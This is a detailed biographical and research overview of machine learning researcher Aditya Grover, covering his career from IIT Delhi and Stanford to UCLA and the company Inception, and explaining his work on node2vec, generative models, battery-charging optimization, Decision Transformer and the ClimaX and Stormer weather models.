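# Aditya Grover: career and research from Stanford to UCLA and Inception

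## Education, appointments and honours

Aditya Grover is a machine learning researcher and an assistant professor of computer science at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He is also a co-founder and the chief technology officer of Inception, a Palo Alto company that builds language models. Most of his research is on generative models, programs that learn from data to produce new, similar examples. At UCLA he leads the Machine Intelligence (MINT) group and, through it, an initiative on climate and energy.

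Grover appears to hold his UCLA and Inception posts at the same time. In September 2026 UCLA's engineering school, UCLA Samueli, still listed him as an assistant professor on its faculty page, *Aditya Grover*, with no mention of leave. A job advert for Inception on the site of the venture firm Innovation Endeavors also describes him as UCLA faculty. Menlo Ventures, one of Inception's investors, wrote in *From the Lab to the Frontier* (2026) of what it took the founders "to walk away from tenure" and build the company. This is weak evidence that Grover resigned, because the phrase covers three people at three universities and an assistant professor normally does not have tenure yet. He could still be on leave, since faculty pages often omit this.

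The arrangement may not last. In November 2026 the news site The Information reported in *Nvidia Nears Acquisition of Diffusion AI Developer for More Than $500 Million* that Nvidia was in advanced talks to buy Inception. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 added in *消息称英伟达将豪掷逾5亿美元，收购“比ChatGPT更快的AI”公司Inception* (2026) that the three founders would probably join Nvidia if the sale went through. By early December neither company had announced a deal.

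### From Delhi to Los Angeles

Grover received a BTech in computer science and engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi in 2015. Mausam and Parag Singla co-advised him there, according to his home page. IIT Delhi gave him its award for the best undergraduate thesis that year, according to his research group's awards page.

He then went to Stanford for a doctorate under Stefano Ermon, with whom he later founded Inception. He spent summers interning at OpenAI (2017), Microsoft Research in Redmond (2018) and Google Brain. The Google internship presumably came last, because a profile he wrote in his fourth year at Stanford, also titled *Aditya Grover*, lists only the other two. In 2018, as a Stanford Teaching Fellow, he taught a new class on deep generative models to more than 150 students. In 2020 Stanford gave him the Walter J. Gores Award, its highest prize for teaching,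 which goes to three or four faculty members and students a year.

Stanford dates his dissertation, *Learning to represent and reason under limited supervision*, to 2020. Besides Ermon, the committee consisted of Moses Charikar, a theoretical computer scientist; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; and Jure Leskovec, who had developed the network method node2vec with Grover.

Grover then held two short appointments. He was a postdoc at UC Berkeley with Pieter Abbeel, who works on robots and reinforcement learning, and a research scientist in the Core ML team at Facebook AI Research (FAIR). He calls his time at FAIR a "gap year". Later biographies refer to Facebook as Meta, the name it took in October 2021.

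According to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Computer Scientist Named Samsung AI Researcher of the Year* (2022), Grover finished at Stanford in 2020 and joined the UCLA faculty in 2021, so the postdoc and the gap year must both fall in between. In an older biography, also titled *Aditya Grover*, he puts Berkeley before Facebook, but neither he nor UCLA gives the months. The two posts may have overlapped, or the postdoc may have lasted only a few months. Nguyen, one of his first doctoral students, began a UCLA doctorate under him in September 2021, according to the curriculum vitae *Tung Nguyen*, so Grover was probably working in Los Angeles by that autumn.

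### The ideas his research depends on

Grover begins his dissertation by observing that machine learning had its major successes on tasks with large labelled datasets or simulators, such as recognising objects and playing games, while people learn to reason with far less instruction. In a labelled dataset, someone has attached the right answer to every example, such as "dog" or "bus" to a photograph. These answers, called supervision, take time and money to produce, and there may be almost none for a rare storm or a new kind of battery. Learning under *limited supervision* means learning with few or no such answers.

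*Generative models* are one way around the shortage of labelled data. A classifier needs labels to train because it learns p(y | x), the probability of a label y given an input x. A generative model can train on the raw data alone because it learns p(x), the distribution of the data themselves, such as which photographs, sentences or weather maps are likely. In one common form of training, the program adjusts its internal numbers until it assigns high probability to the examples in the dataset. The trained model can then produce new examples, which is how chatbots and image generators work.

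A related aim is representation learning, in which a model turns each object into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar objects. Another program can then use these lists instead of the raw objects, and may need only a few labels.

Many of the models in Grover's later papers are *transformers*, the neural network design behind most language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of elements, such as words, patches of a weather map or successive moves in a game. For each element, it computes a weight for every element it may draw on, with the weights adding up to one. It then builds a new description of the element from a weighted sum of information about the elements it draws on. It repeats this over many layers, so distant elements can influence one another, and training determines which ones matter.

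*Reinforcement learning* trains a program by trial and reward instead of by correct examples. At each step the program observes a situation, picks an action and receives a number, called the reward. The goal is a rule for picking actions that makes the total reward as large as possible. A program learning chess this way might get a reward only at the end, for winning, and must work out which of its forty moves helped it win. Grover often uses a broader term, sequential decision making, for any problem in which early choices affect later ones.

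### The MINT group and its collaborators

Grover says the MINT group aims to develop AI systems that interact and reason with limited supervision. An early, undated list on the group's site has four doctoral students, four master's students and four undergraduates. The doctoral students did much of the work described in later sections.

Tung Nguyen works on foundation models for science and climate. Researchers train these large models once on broad data, then adapt them to many tasks. Nguyen is the first author of the weather models ClimaX and Stormer. Nguyen's *Recent news* also lists ExPT, a model for designing experiments from only a few results, and a best-paper prize for Stormer at a climate workshop of the 2024 ICLR conference.

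Siyan Zhao has worked mainly on language models and decision making. Zhao's personal page lists Decision Stacks, which builds reinforcement learning out of separate generative modules; Group Preference Optimization, which fits a language model to the preferences of a particular group of people; and d1, which uses reinforcement learning to improve reasoning in diffusion language models, the kind that Inception sells.

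The other two have second advisers at UCLA. Hritik Bansal, whom Grover advises jointly with Kai-Wei Chang, worked on CleanCLIP, a defence against attackers who plant bad examples in the training data of models that link images and text. Bansal also led MedMax, a dataset for training biomedical assistants that handle text and images. Daniel Israel's other adviser is Guy Van den Broeck, whose StarAI Lab lists Israel under *Current Members*. With Zhao, Israel wrote the paper on Prepacking, a faster way for language models to process batches of prompts. Meihua Dang, one of the master's students, has since moved to Stanford for a doctorate.

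Bansal and Chang also co-wrote *LaViDa* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2025), which added image understanding to a diffusion language model. The paper links Grover's university research to his company's business.

The climate projects draw on people outside computer science departments. ClimaX, which began as a collaboration with Microsoft, has Johannes Brandstetter, Ashish Kapoor and Jayesh Gupta among its co-authors, according to ML Anthology's bibliography *Nguyen, Tung*. Stormer's co-authors include Ian Foster and Sandeep Madireddy of Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre. In *Community Perspective*, an interview with Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy that funds part of this work, Grover said that the Argonne researchers brought experience in high-performance computing and in modelling regional and global weather. He also named Karen McKinnon, a UCLA climate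 scientist who helps the group think about longer timescales, where the atmosphere becomes chaotic.

Most of the climate work falls under ML4Climate, an initiative in which members of the MINT group and outside partners do research, write software and teach. Its main software is ClimateLearn, an open library that other researchers can use to train and compare climate models. Its teaching has included a tutorial on predicting climate extremes, which Grover and three colleagues gave at a NeurIPS workshop in 2022. Grover is also an affiliate of UCLA's Institute of the Environment and Sustainability.

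### Prizes and grants

The dissertation won the 2021 doctoral prize of SIGKDD, the data-mining section of the Association for Computing Machinery, which picks one dissertation a year worldwide. Also in 2021, Grover shared an Outstanding Paper Award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, for Moser Flow, written with Noam Rozen, Maximilian Nickel and Yaron Lipman. The paper presents a generative model for data on curved surfaces such as the globe.

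Samsung named him one of its AI Researchers of the Year in 2022. The award is for researchers under 35 and came with $30,000. According to UCLA Samueli, a committee led by Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio chose five people from more than 150 candidates. He also received research awards from Adobe in 2021, from Meta and Sony in 2022, and later from Amazon and Google. As a student, he held a Microsoft Research fellowship from 2017 to 2019.

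The US National Academy of Sciences made him a Kavli Fellow in 2023. In November of that year *Forbes* named him to its 2024 "30 Under 30" list in science, so biographies disagree about the year. The magazine chose him for his AI models for scientific simulation, according to UCLA Samueli's *Two UCLA Computer Science Professors Named to Forbes 30 Under 30 List* (2023). ML4Climate describes ClimaX as the first *foundation model* for weather and climate. The UCLA announcement overstates this by calling it the first AI-based weather and climate model.

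Grover is one of 19 early-career fellows in the 2023 cohort of AI2050, a programme of Schmidt Sciences. Schmidt Sciences is the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his wife Wendy. UCLA announced the award in March 2024, and its faculty page dates it to that year. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Computer Science Professor Named AI2050 Fellow* (2024) reported a grant of $300,000 over two years for a model that forecasts extreme weather. Seven months later, UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Computer Science Professor Receives NSF CAREER Award* (2024) described the fellowship differently, as supporting research towards AI systems "aligned with human values by 2050".

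Schmidt Sciences, which funds the project, lists it in *Aditya Grover* under "Great Opportunities", the heading for using AI on humanity's large problems. This project is therefore not a grant for AI alignment, the effort to make a model's behaviour fit what people want, although the second description could suggest that. The plan mentions "modern alignment techniques" as a means of fine-tuning the weather model to take in expert knowledge of the atmosphere.

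In 2024, Grover received the National Science Foundation (NSF) CAREER award, the agency's highest honour for early-career faculty. The award, worth $500,000 over five years, is his largest individual grant on record. It funds research on generative models for science, which must be highly reliable, combine large and dissimilar datasets, and run with little human supervision. Grover also plans to study how such models can help with simulation, forecasting and the design of experiments.

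Schmidt Sciences also says he was named to *MIT Technology Review*'s list of innovators under 35 and received IIT Delhi's GOLD award for young alumni. It gives no year for either, and his UCLA faculty page does not include either in its list of awards.

In 2025 he received the Computers and Thought Award, which the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) gives to early-career researchers. The citation, reproduced in UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Computer Scientist Aditya Grover Receives Top Early Career AI Award* (2025), honours him for "uniting deep generative models, representation learning, and reinforcement learning" and for applying them to science. His colleague Van den Broeck won the same award in 2019.

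## Research from 2015 to 2021: networks, generative models, batteries and decisions

Grover's publication list begins in 2015 with two conference papers. He wrote one on planning with his IIT Delhi advisers Mausam and Singla, and one on weather forecasting with Ashish Kapoor and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. He returned to weather forecasting at UCLA.

Much of his work over the next five years fits the plan of his dissertation. In it, Grover starts with generative models because they can learn without labels. He then extends them to relational data (data about how things are connected) and learns embeddings, again without labels. Finally, he applies the models to two scientific problems: reconstructing a signal from few measurements and choosing which battery experiments to run. He was first or joint first author of the main papers on these subjects. Other people led the best-documented papers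 from his time at Berkeley and Facebook.

### node2vec: embeddings for networks

The work on relational data began with networks, which consist of nodes, such as people, and edges that join them, such as friendships. To guess a blogger's interests from a network, a program needs a numerical description of each node. Researchers often designed these descriptions by hand, but *node2vec* (Grover and Leskovec, 2016) learned them.

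node2vec adapted Skip-gram, a method that gives similar embeddings to words that appear near the same other words. Nodes in a network have no word order, so node2vec generates sequences of nodes by random walks and treats these as sentences. Training adjusts each node's embedding to predict the nodes that appear near it on the walks. If f(u) is the embedding of node u, the predicted probability of finding node n nearby is proportional to exp(f(n) · f(u)), so it rises as the two embeddings point in more similar directions.

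An earlier method, DeepWalk, already did this with walkers that choose every neighbour with equal probability. Grover and Leskovec added a bias that depends on where the walker has just been. Suppose it has moved from node t to node v. Each neighbour of v then gets a weight:

- 1/p for t itself, which would mean turning back
- 1 for a node that is also a neighbour of t
- 1/q for a node two steps away from t.

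Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives its probability. With p = 4, q = 0.5 and one neighbour of each kind, the weights are 0.25, 1 and 2. The walker then has about an 8% chance of turning back, a 31% chance of staying close to t and a 62% chance of moving outward. Setting both p and q to 1 gives DeepWalk.

The two settings matter because nodes can be alike in different ways. They may belong to the same community, or they may play the same role in different communities, as two local organisers do. Grover and Leskovec illustrated this with a network of the 77 characters in *Les Misérables*, linked when they appear together. With q = 0.5, the embeddings grouped characters from the same subplot. With q = 2, which keeps the walker near its starting node, they grouped characters with similar roles, such as those who connect different subplots. A node's immediate surroundings are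 often enough to show that it is a hub or a bridge, while finding the extent of a community takes a longer walk.

In the main tests, a simple classifier labelled nodes from their embeddings after training on half of the nodes. The score was macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts rare labels as much as common ones. On a network of 10,312 bloggers, node2vec scored 0.258 and DeepWalk 0.211, a gain of 22%. The gain was also 22% on a network of words from Wikipedia, but only 1% on a network of human proteins, where the best settings were close to an unbiased walk. The largest gain over DeepWalk, 26.7%, came on the blogger network with 70% of the nodes labelled. Part of node2vec's advantage may come from tuning, since Grover and Leskovec chose p and q using labels on 10% of the data, and DeepWalk has no such settings.

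They also removed half of the edges from three networks and tested whether the embeddings could identify the missing ones. Their headline gain of 12.6% comes from a network of astrophysicists who had written papers together. On that network, node2vec scored 0.937 and the best hand-designed formula scored 0.832, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But DeepWalk scored 0.934 on the same network and tied with node2vec on Facebook friendships, so most of this gain came from learning embeddings rather than from the biased walk.

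node2vec was computationally efficient, handling a million nodes in under four hours, and other researchers began to study the method itself. *Analysis of node2vec random walks on networks* (2020) examined its random walk mathematically, because little was known about how the walk behaves four years after node2vec was published. Grover moved on to embeddings of interacting agents (2018) and to Graphite (2019), a generative model of whole graphs.

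### Likelihood, realism and the correction of bias

In 2017 the two main ways to train a generative model of images were maximum likelihood and adversarial training. Maximum likelihood training raises the probability that the model assigns to real images. In adversarial training, a generator network makes images and a discriminator network learns to tell them from real ones, while the generator learns to fool the discriminator. These generative adversarial networks (GANs) made sharper pictures, but nobody could compute the exact probability they assigned to an image, so it was hard to compare the two approaches.

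Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017), in *Flow-GAN*, got around this by building the generator as a normalizing flow, a series of reversible steps that turns random noise z into an image x. Running the steps backwards recovers the noise behind any image, and the image's probability follows from

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|.

The last term corrects for how much the steps stretch or squeeze space around the image. The same network could now train either way, or on a mixture of both goals, with λ setting the weight on likelihood.

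| Training | Digits: sample score | Digits: log-likelihood | Photos: sample score | Photos: bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 7.42 | 3,335 | 2.92 | 3.54 |
| Adversarial | 9.24 | 1,604 | 5.76 | 8.53 |
| Mixture | 9.37 | 3,343 | 3.90 | 4.21 |

The digits come from the MNIST dataset and the small photographs from CIFAR-10. Higher is better in every column except the last. Adversarial training gave better samples than maximum likelihood but much worse likelihoods, which worsened as training continued. The mixture beat both pure methods on the digits, but on the harder photographs its results fell between theirs.

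Grover and colleagues then compared the GAN with a very crude model that places an equal blob of probability around every training image. With blobs of the right width, this model beat the GAN on both measures. The result also casts doubt on the measures, because the crude model scored well while doing little more than repeating its training images with noise. Grover used flows again in AlignFlow (2020), a method for learning from several kinds of data at once.

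A model trained either way still makes errors, such as producing one kind of image too often, and these bias any average computed from its samples. *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting* (Grover, Song and colleagues, 2019) corrects these averages without changing the model. Grover led the project, which he started as an intern at Microsoft Research.

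The standard correction weights each sample x by p(x)/m(x), where p(x) is its true probability and m(x) is its probability under the model. Both are usually unknown, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. The classifier trains on equal numbers of real and generated samples and outputs c, the probability that a given sample is real. For a perfect classifier, c = p/(p + m), so c/(1 − c) = p/m. A generated sample with c = 0.8 therefore gets a weight of 4, because the model generates too few samples like it, while one with c = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.25.

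Grover and colleagues tested the weights on three kinds of task:

- On CIFAR-10 photographs, the weights reduced the bias in standard quality scores by 23% for one image model and 13% for another, on average.
- On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters with only 20 examples of each, a classifier trained on real images was 66.0% accurate. Adding generated images did not help, but adding them with weights raised accuracy to 68.2%.
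- In three simulated robot tasks, they used a learned simulator to predict how well a control program would do. Weighting cut the prediction error by half. For a swimming robot whose true score was 36.7, the estimate went from 100.4 to 25.7.

The weights are accurate only if the classifier's probabilities are. If 80% of images like a certain one are real but an overconfident classifier gives c = 0.95, the weight is 19 instead of 4. A few such samples can dominate an average. Grover and colleagues checked their classifiers for this problem and found them well calibrated, meaning the probabilities matched how often samples were real. The classifier did give very low weights to some good generated characters, possibly because small flaws, such as a blurry speck, marked the images as artificial. Rescaling the weights in each batch to add up to one worked best against extreme values. The corrected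 scores on CIFAR-10 were still much worse than those for real images, so the method reduced the bias but did not remove it. Kristy Choi later led a related paper with Grover and Ermon, *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (2020), on bias that comes from the training data.

### Choosing battery experiments

One of the dissertation's two applications, signal reconstruction, belongs to compressed sensing, the study of how to recover something large, such as an image, from far fewer measurements than it has pixels. This requires some prior knowledge of what the answer probably looks like, which a generative model can learn from data. Grover worked on this with Manik Dhar and Ermon in 2018, and with Ermon alone in *Uncertainty Autoencoders* (2019).

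The battery project involved physical experiments as well as software. In *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning*, Attia, Grover and colleagues (2020) looked for a way to charge a lithium-ion battery to 80% in ten minutes while wearing it out as little as possible. Peter Attia, a materials scientist in William Chueh's group at Stanford, and Grover contributed equally as first authors. Chueh, Ermon and Richard Braatz of MIT were the corresponding authors.

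The team had 224 candidate charging protocols, each with a different pattern of current. Running one battery until it had lost a fifth of its capacity took about 40 days. Their equipment held 48 batteries at a time, so testing every protocol three times would have taken about 560 days, compared with 16 days for the new method.

The method saved time in two ways, the first of which was early prediction. The team stopped each test after 100 charging cycles, or about four days, and used a simple linear model to estimate the battery's total life from changes in its voltage and capacity. The model, trained on 41 batteries already run to failure, was similar to one that co-author Kristen Severson had published earlier. Its typical error was 80 cycles, compared with an average predicted life of 905 cycles.

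Bayesian optimization then reduced the number of tests. The algorithm keeps an estimate of battery life for every protocol, along with a measure of how uncertain each estimate is. A result for one protocol also shifts the estimates for similar ones, so the algorithm can learn about protocols that nobody has tried. It built partly on earlier work by Grover on choosing between options when results arrive late. The loop ran as follows:

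1. The team charged and discharged 48 batteries for 100 cycles, with protocols picked at random in the first round.
2. The linear model predicted how long each battery would last.
3. The algorithm updated its estimates for all 224 protocols.
4. It chose the next 48 tests, favouring protocols that looked good or were still very uncertain.

After four rounds, the team had never tested 117 of the protocols and had used two thirds of the batteries on about a fifth of the protocols.

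To check the outcome, they ran five batteries to failure on each of nine protocols. The loop had ranked these nine nearly in the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Surprisingly, the best protocols kept the current nearly constant, though battery researchers generally recommended lowering it as the battery fills.

Comparing 16 days with 560 somewhat overstates the time saved. Testing every protocol once instead of three times would have taken about 200 days, and the 16 days exclude the time spent collecting data on the first 41 batteries. A fairer figure is probably the 15-fold speedup the loop achieved in a direct comparison with random search without early prediction. The experiment covered only one type of commercial battery at one ambient temperature, so the winning protocols may not suit other batteries.

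Stanford patented the method in the US, with Grover among the inventors, and offers it for licensing. Other groups have since changed parts of the loop. Zhang, Han and Xiong (2023), in *Feature-Driven Closed-Loop Optimization for Battery Fast Charging Design with Machine Learning*, dropped the life predictor and instead optimised an early measurement closely linked to battery life. *LLMs as Representation Generators for Gradient‐Free Scientific Optimization* (2026) uses language models to write charging rules that respond to the battery's current state, though so far only in simulation. The review *From state estimation to active intelligence* (2026) describes the same shift from finding one fixed protocol to adapting charging as a battery ages.

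### Decisions as prediction

At Berkeley and Facebook, Grover worked on offline reinforcement learning, in which programs learn to make decisions from records of what others did, rather than choosing their own experiments as the battery algorithm did. This is useful where trial and error would be slow or dangerous. Most methods estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. These estimates are partly based on one another, so errors can build up.

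*Decision Transformer* (2021) replaced this with the kind of prediction language models do. Lili Chen and Kevin Lu of Berkeley led the work equally, and Aravind Srinivas and Igor Mordatch advised it. Grover, then at Facebook, was the fifth of nine authors. Lu also led two other papers with Grover, Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, on lifelong learning and on new uses for pretrained transformers.

Decision Transformer turns each recorded attempt at a task into a sequence with three entries per step: the reward still to come, the situation and the action. A transformer learns to predict each action from the entries before it. A user then requests a total reward, such as 100, and the model outputs an action that tended to go with that result in the recorded attempts. If the action earns 10, the requested reward drops to 90 for the next step, and the process repeats until the task ends.

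Chen and colleagues compared Decision Transformer mainly with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a leading method that deliberately keeps its reward estimates low. On nine datasets of simulated walking and running robots, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 and CQL 63.9, where 100 is expert level. It roughly matched or beat CQL on three of four Atari games but was far behind on the fourth, Qbert, by 15 points to 104. It did best on a task in which the program must pick up a key long before reaching the door it opens. After training on 10,000 random attempts, it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 13% for CQL.

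Chen and colleagues also trained a simpler program to copy only the most successful attempts in the data. It equalled Decision Transformer on the key task and on many of the robot datasets, but did much worse on Atari, where data were scarce. Its strong results on the other tests are also partly artificial, because finding the right share of attempts to copy requires trying the program out in the real task.

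A deeper problem is that a good result may be due to luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with three actions that appear equally often in the data. One always pays 1, another sometimes pays 1 but loses 2.5 on average, and the third is also a losing gamble. A third of the attempts that earned exactly 1 came from the first gamble. A model asked for a reward of 1 will therefore take that gamble a third of the time and average (1/3 × −2.5) + (2/3 × 1) = −0.17. More data would not help, because the model correctly learns how often each action preceded a reward of 1. The problem does not show up in most standard tests, because chance plays little part in them.

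Chen and colleagues had partly foreseen this, suggesting in their conclusion that a later version could use a range of possible rewards instead of a single number when outcomes are random. Paster and colleagues offered a different remedy, called ESPER. It groups recorded attempts by how the program behaved, while removing information about luck, and replaces each attempt's reward with the average for its group. On the gambling task, this raised the best score from about 0 to the maximum of 1. Scores also rose from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against a randomised opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048. ESPER still trains a transformer to predict actions, so the criticism applies to asking for a raw reward and not to treating decisions as prediction. The uncorrected version still beat CQL at Connect Four but lost to it on the other two tasks.

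Decision Transformer also cannot improve by practice, since it only learns from existing records. Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022), in *Online Decision Transformer*, found that it collapsed when they simply let it collect new data. Qinqing Zheng of Meta led this follow-up, and Grover was its last author. They made three main changes:

- The model outputs a range of possible actions and picks one at random, so that it tries new things. A constraint keeps enough randomness on average over a stretch of steps, which still allows precise actions where they matter.
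- It learns from a memory of whole attempts, starting with the best ones in the old data.
- If the model asks for 100 and earns 60, the memory records the attempt as an example of how to earn 60.

The resulting method was competitive with the best methods on the robot tests and improved more than they did during practice. However, it seems to need the old data. *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2024) reports that it performed poorly when it had to learn from practice alone, though Zheng and colleagues did not design it for that.

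Researchers still build on both versions. *OnDeFog* (2026) adapts the online version to cases where some observations are missing. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a chapter on Decision Transformer and its successors. It identifies the main weakness as difficulty with "stitching", or combining the good start of one recorded attempt with the good end of another, and covers two variants meant to fix this. Grover's UCLA group later used transformers to predict people's preferences.

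### Moser Flow

Grover's other main project at Facebook returned to normalizing flows. Noam Rozen of the Weizmann Institute led it, with Yaron Lipman as senior author. In *Moser Flow*, Rozen, Grover and colleagues (2021) sought a faster method for curved surfaces than earlier flows, which had to solve a differential equation repeatedly during training. Moser Flow solves the equation only when it generates new points. It starts from a simple distribution ν, such as an even spread over the globe, and a neural network learns a field of arrows u that describes how to move probability. The new density is ν − div(u), where the divergence div(u) measures how much more flows out of a point than into it. The total probability stays at one because whatever leaves one place arrives at another. A penalty in training keeps the density from going negative, but it requires sampling points across the whole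 surface, which becomes harder as the number of dimensions grows. On maps of volcanic eruptions, earthquakes, floods and wildfires, Moser Flow fitted the data 49% better on average than the earlier method. In 2022 Heli Ben-Hamu led another paper on flows on curved surfaces, with Lipman, Grover and others.

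## Research at UCLA: weather forecasting and the preferences of groups

Two of Grover's main subjects at UCLA have been weather forecasting and fitting language models to people's preferences. Both required working with data that vary by source, because climate simulations record different variables and groups of people answer the same question differently.

### From weather balloons to ClimaX

Conventional forecasts come from computers that solve equations for how air, heat and moisture move. The usual standard for comparison is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. In 2015, as an undergraduate intern at Microsoft Research, Grover tried to forecast from past observations instead.

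In *A Deep Hybrid Model for Weather Forecasting* (2015), Grover, Kapoor and Horvitz used records from weather balloons released at 60 US stations. Their system used decision trees to predict wind, pressure, temperature and dew point separately for each station. A statistical method then estimated values for the places between stations, treating two places as similar if they were close together and had similar winds, pressure and temperature. Finally, a neural network favoured combinations of values that tend to occur in real weather. Microsoft reported that the system beat a traditional model at forecasting the next 24 hours. Grover said at the time that the project was "the driving factor that pushed me towards applying to graduate school".

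By 2023 several neural networks could compete with IFS, but each was built for a single task. In *ClimaX*, Nguyen, Brandstetter and colleagues (2023) set out to build a foundation model instead. Their first problem was a shortage of data, because the record of real weather grows only as time passes. They therefore pretrained ClimaX on climate simulations, in which physics-based models produce artificial weather for the whole globe. They used five sets of simulations from CMIP6, an international project that compares climate models. These run from 1850 to 2015 in six-hour steps.

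The simulations do not all contain the same variables. Earlier networks treated a weather map like a photograph, with temperature, wind and so on in place of red, green and blue, so every map needed the same variables. ClimaX cuts the map of each variable into small patches and turns each patch into its own embedding. If a dataset lacks humidity, the model receives fewer embeddings.

This flexibility makes the input very long. On the coarser of the two grids that Nguyen and colleagues used, each map has 512 patches, so 48 variables give 24,576 embeddings. A transformer compares embeddings in pairs, so the computation grows with the square of their number. ClimaX therefore first merges the 48 embeddings at each location into one, using weights learned in training. This leaves 512 embeddings and reduces the number of pairs by a factor of about 2,300.

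In pretraining, the model receives the weather at one moment and a lead time, picked at random between six hours and a week, and predicts the weather after that interval. Training reduces the squared error, averaged over all variables and grid cells, with more weight on cells near the equator because they cover more area. The data doesn't need labeling because the simulation already includes the later weather.

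To fine-tune the model for forecasting, Nguyen and colleagues trained it further on ERA5, the European centre's reconstruction of past weather from observations and its own forecasting model. They got the best results by training a separate copy for each of four variables at each of seven lead times. Each of the 28 copies took about 15 hours to train on a machine with eight graphics processors. A single copy for all variables did almost as well, except on temperature near the ground. Repeating six-hour forecasts also took less computing, but became much less accurate after the first day because the errors accumulated.

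Some tasks involve variables that were not in ClimaX's pretraining data. In one of these, ClimateBench, the model predicts a year's temperature and rainfall from emissions of carbon dioxide and three other pollutants. The team replaced ClimaX's first and last layers for this task and kept the transformer in the middle almost unchanged. This version had an error score of 0.297 on surface temperature, compared with 0.327 for the best earlier method. But the same network without pretraining scored 0.305, so most of the gain came from the network's design. Pretraining helped much more in predicting the difference between daily high and low temperatures, where it cut the error score from 15.8 to 10.7. On rainfall, ClimaX only roughly matched the earlier method.

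### ClimaX against its rivals

Nguyen and colleagues compared ClimaX with three other neural networks (Nvidia's FourCastNet, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast) and with IFS. The table gives the typical error, in degrees Celsius, for air temperature two metres above the ground.

| Lead time | ClimaX | FourCastNet | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | IFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.19 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.02 |
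| 3 days | 1.47 | 1.38 | 1.05 | 0.94 | 1.30 |
| 7 days | 2.17 | 2.54 | 2.06 | 1.88 | 2.23 |
| 14 days | 2.67 | – | – | – | 3.30 |

ClimaX was less accurate than all the other models for the first few days of the forecast, then more accurate than FourCastNet and IFS. GraphCast was the most accurate throughout the first week. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the three other networks are not directly comparable with ClimaX, because those networks were trained on a grid with about 32 times as many points as the finer of ClimaX's two grids.

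ClimaX's lead over IFS at two weeks is less impressive than it looks. ClimaX's error barely rises after that, to 2.74 degrees at one month, so at this range it is probably predicting something close to the seasonal average. Such a forecast has a low typical error because it avoids extreme predictions, which can be far off. ClimaX and IFS tied at 0.85 on another measure, the correlation between predicted and actual departures from average temperature.

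### Stormer: many routes to one forecast

The group's next model, Stormer, was designed mainly for forecasting. In *Scaling transformer neural networks for skillful and reliable medium-range weather forecasting*, Nguyen, Shah and colleagues (2023) kept ClimaX's way of merging variables but dropped the simulations and trained the model only on ERA5. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2024.

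ClimaX forecast the target day directly, which is difficult because weather is chaotic. Stormer moves in steps of 6, 12 or 24 hours, starting each step from its previous prediction. At each step, it predicts how the weather will change instead of what it will be. Short steps worked better for the next few days, while long steps worked better beyond a week because fewer errors accumulated. Nguyen and colleagues therefore trained one model on all three step lengths, picking the length at random and giving it to the model as an input.

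A single model can then forecast the same day using different sequences of steps. There are already six sequences for a forecast one day ahead, such as four steps of 6 hours, or one of 12 followed by two of 6. For the main results, the team tried 128 sequences for each lead time on data from 2019, then averaged the forecasts from the best 32 when testing on data from 2020.

Two other changes affected training:

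- Errors near the ground counted for more than errors high in the atmosphere, an idea from GraphCast.
- After learning single steps, the model practised chains of four and then eight, so that it learned to cope with its own mistakes.

For forecasts of one to five days, Stormer roughly matched or beat Pangu-Weather and was slightly less accurate than GraphCast. From day six it beat both. At 14 days its error was 10–20% lower than GraphCast's on all nine variables tested, and it was the only one of the three that still beat the historical average.

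Part of this advantage comes from averaging several forecasts, whereas Pangu-Weather and GraphCast each supplied only one. Forecasts drift apart after about a week, and their average has a lower typical error than most of them. But averaging can also smooth away the storms that people most need to know about. Nguyen and colleagues show that Stormer forecast the position and strength of a record-breaking cyclone near Alaska in December 2020 five days ahead, but one example is little evidence of how often it would miss such a storm.

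The savings in data and computing are clearer. Stormer used about 90 times less data than GraphCast and 190 times less than Pangu-Weather. It trained in under a day on 128 graphics processors, whereas Pangu-Weather needed 60 days on 192 older ones. The difference matters because a university group usually cannot pay for months of computing. Accuracy was still improving as the team made the model larger and the patches smaller, so Stormer had probably not reached its limit.

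Other groups have since built larger models similar to ClimaX. *Deep Learning and Foundation Models for Weather Prediction* (2025), a survey, lists Aurora, trained on more than a million hours of weather and climate data, and Prithvi WxC, which has 2.3 billion parameters and uses 160 variables. Nguyen also led AtmosArena, a set of tests for comparing such models.

In his interview with Schmidt Sciences, apparently from 2024, Grover said that many established weather agencies accepted that AI tends to predict the major variables better than conventional systems up to one or two weeks ahead. Beyond about two weeks, he said, no system can on average predict a single value better than the historical average, so forecasters should give a range instead. He called forecasts for the coming weeks and seasons the next frontier, and said they would help farmers decide when to plant, for example. Atmos,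 the model that his AI2050 fellowship funds, is supposed to estimate its own uncertainty reliably. Grover also co-wrote ChaosBench (2024), a set of tests for forecasts at these longer ranges.

### Measuring what people prefer

Developers often align a language model by asking people to judge its responses and training it to produce responses they would like. People can rate each response, for example from 1 to 7, or rank two responses by picking the better one. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal, Dang and Grover tested whether the two methods agree.

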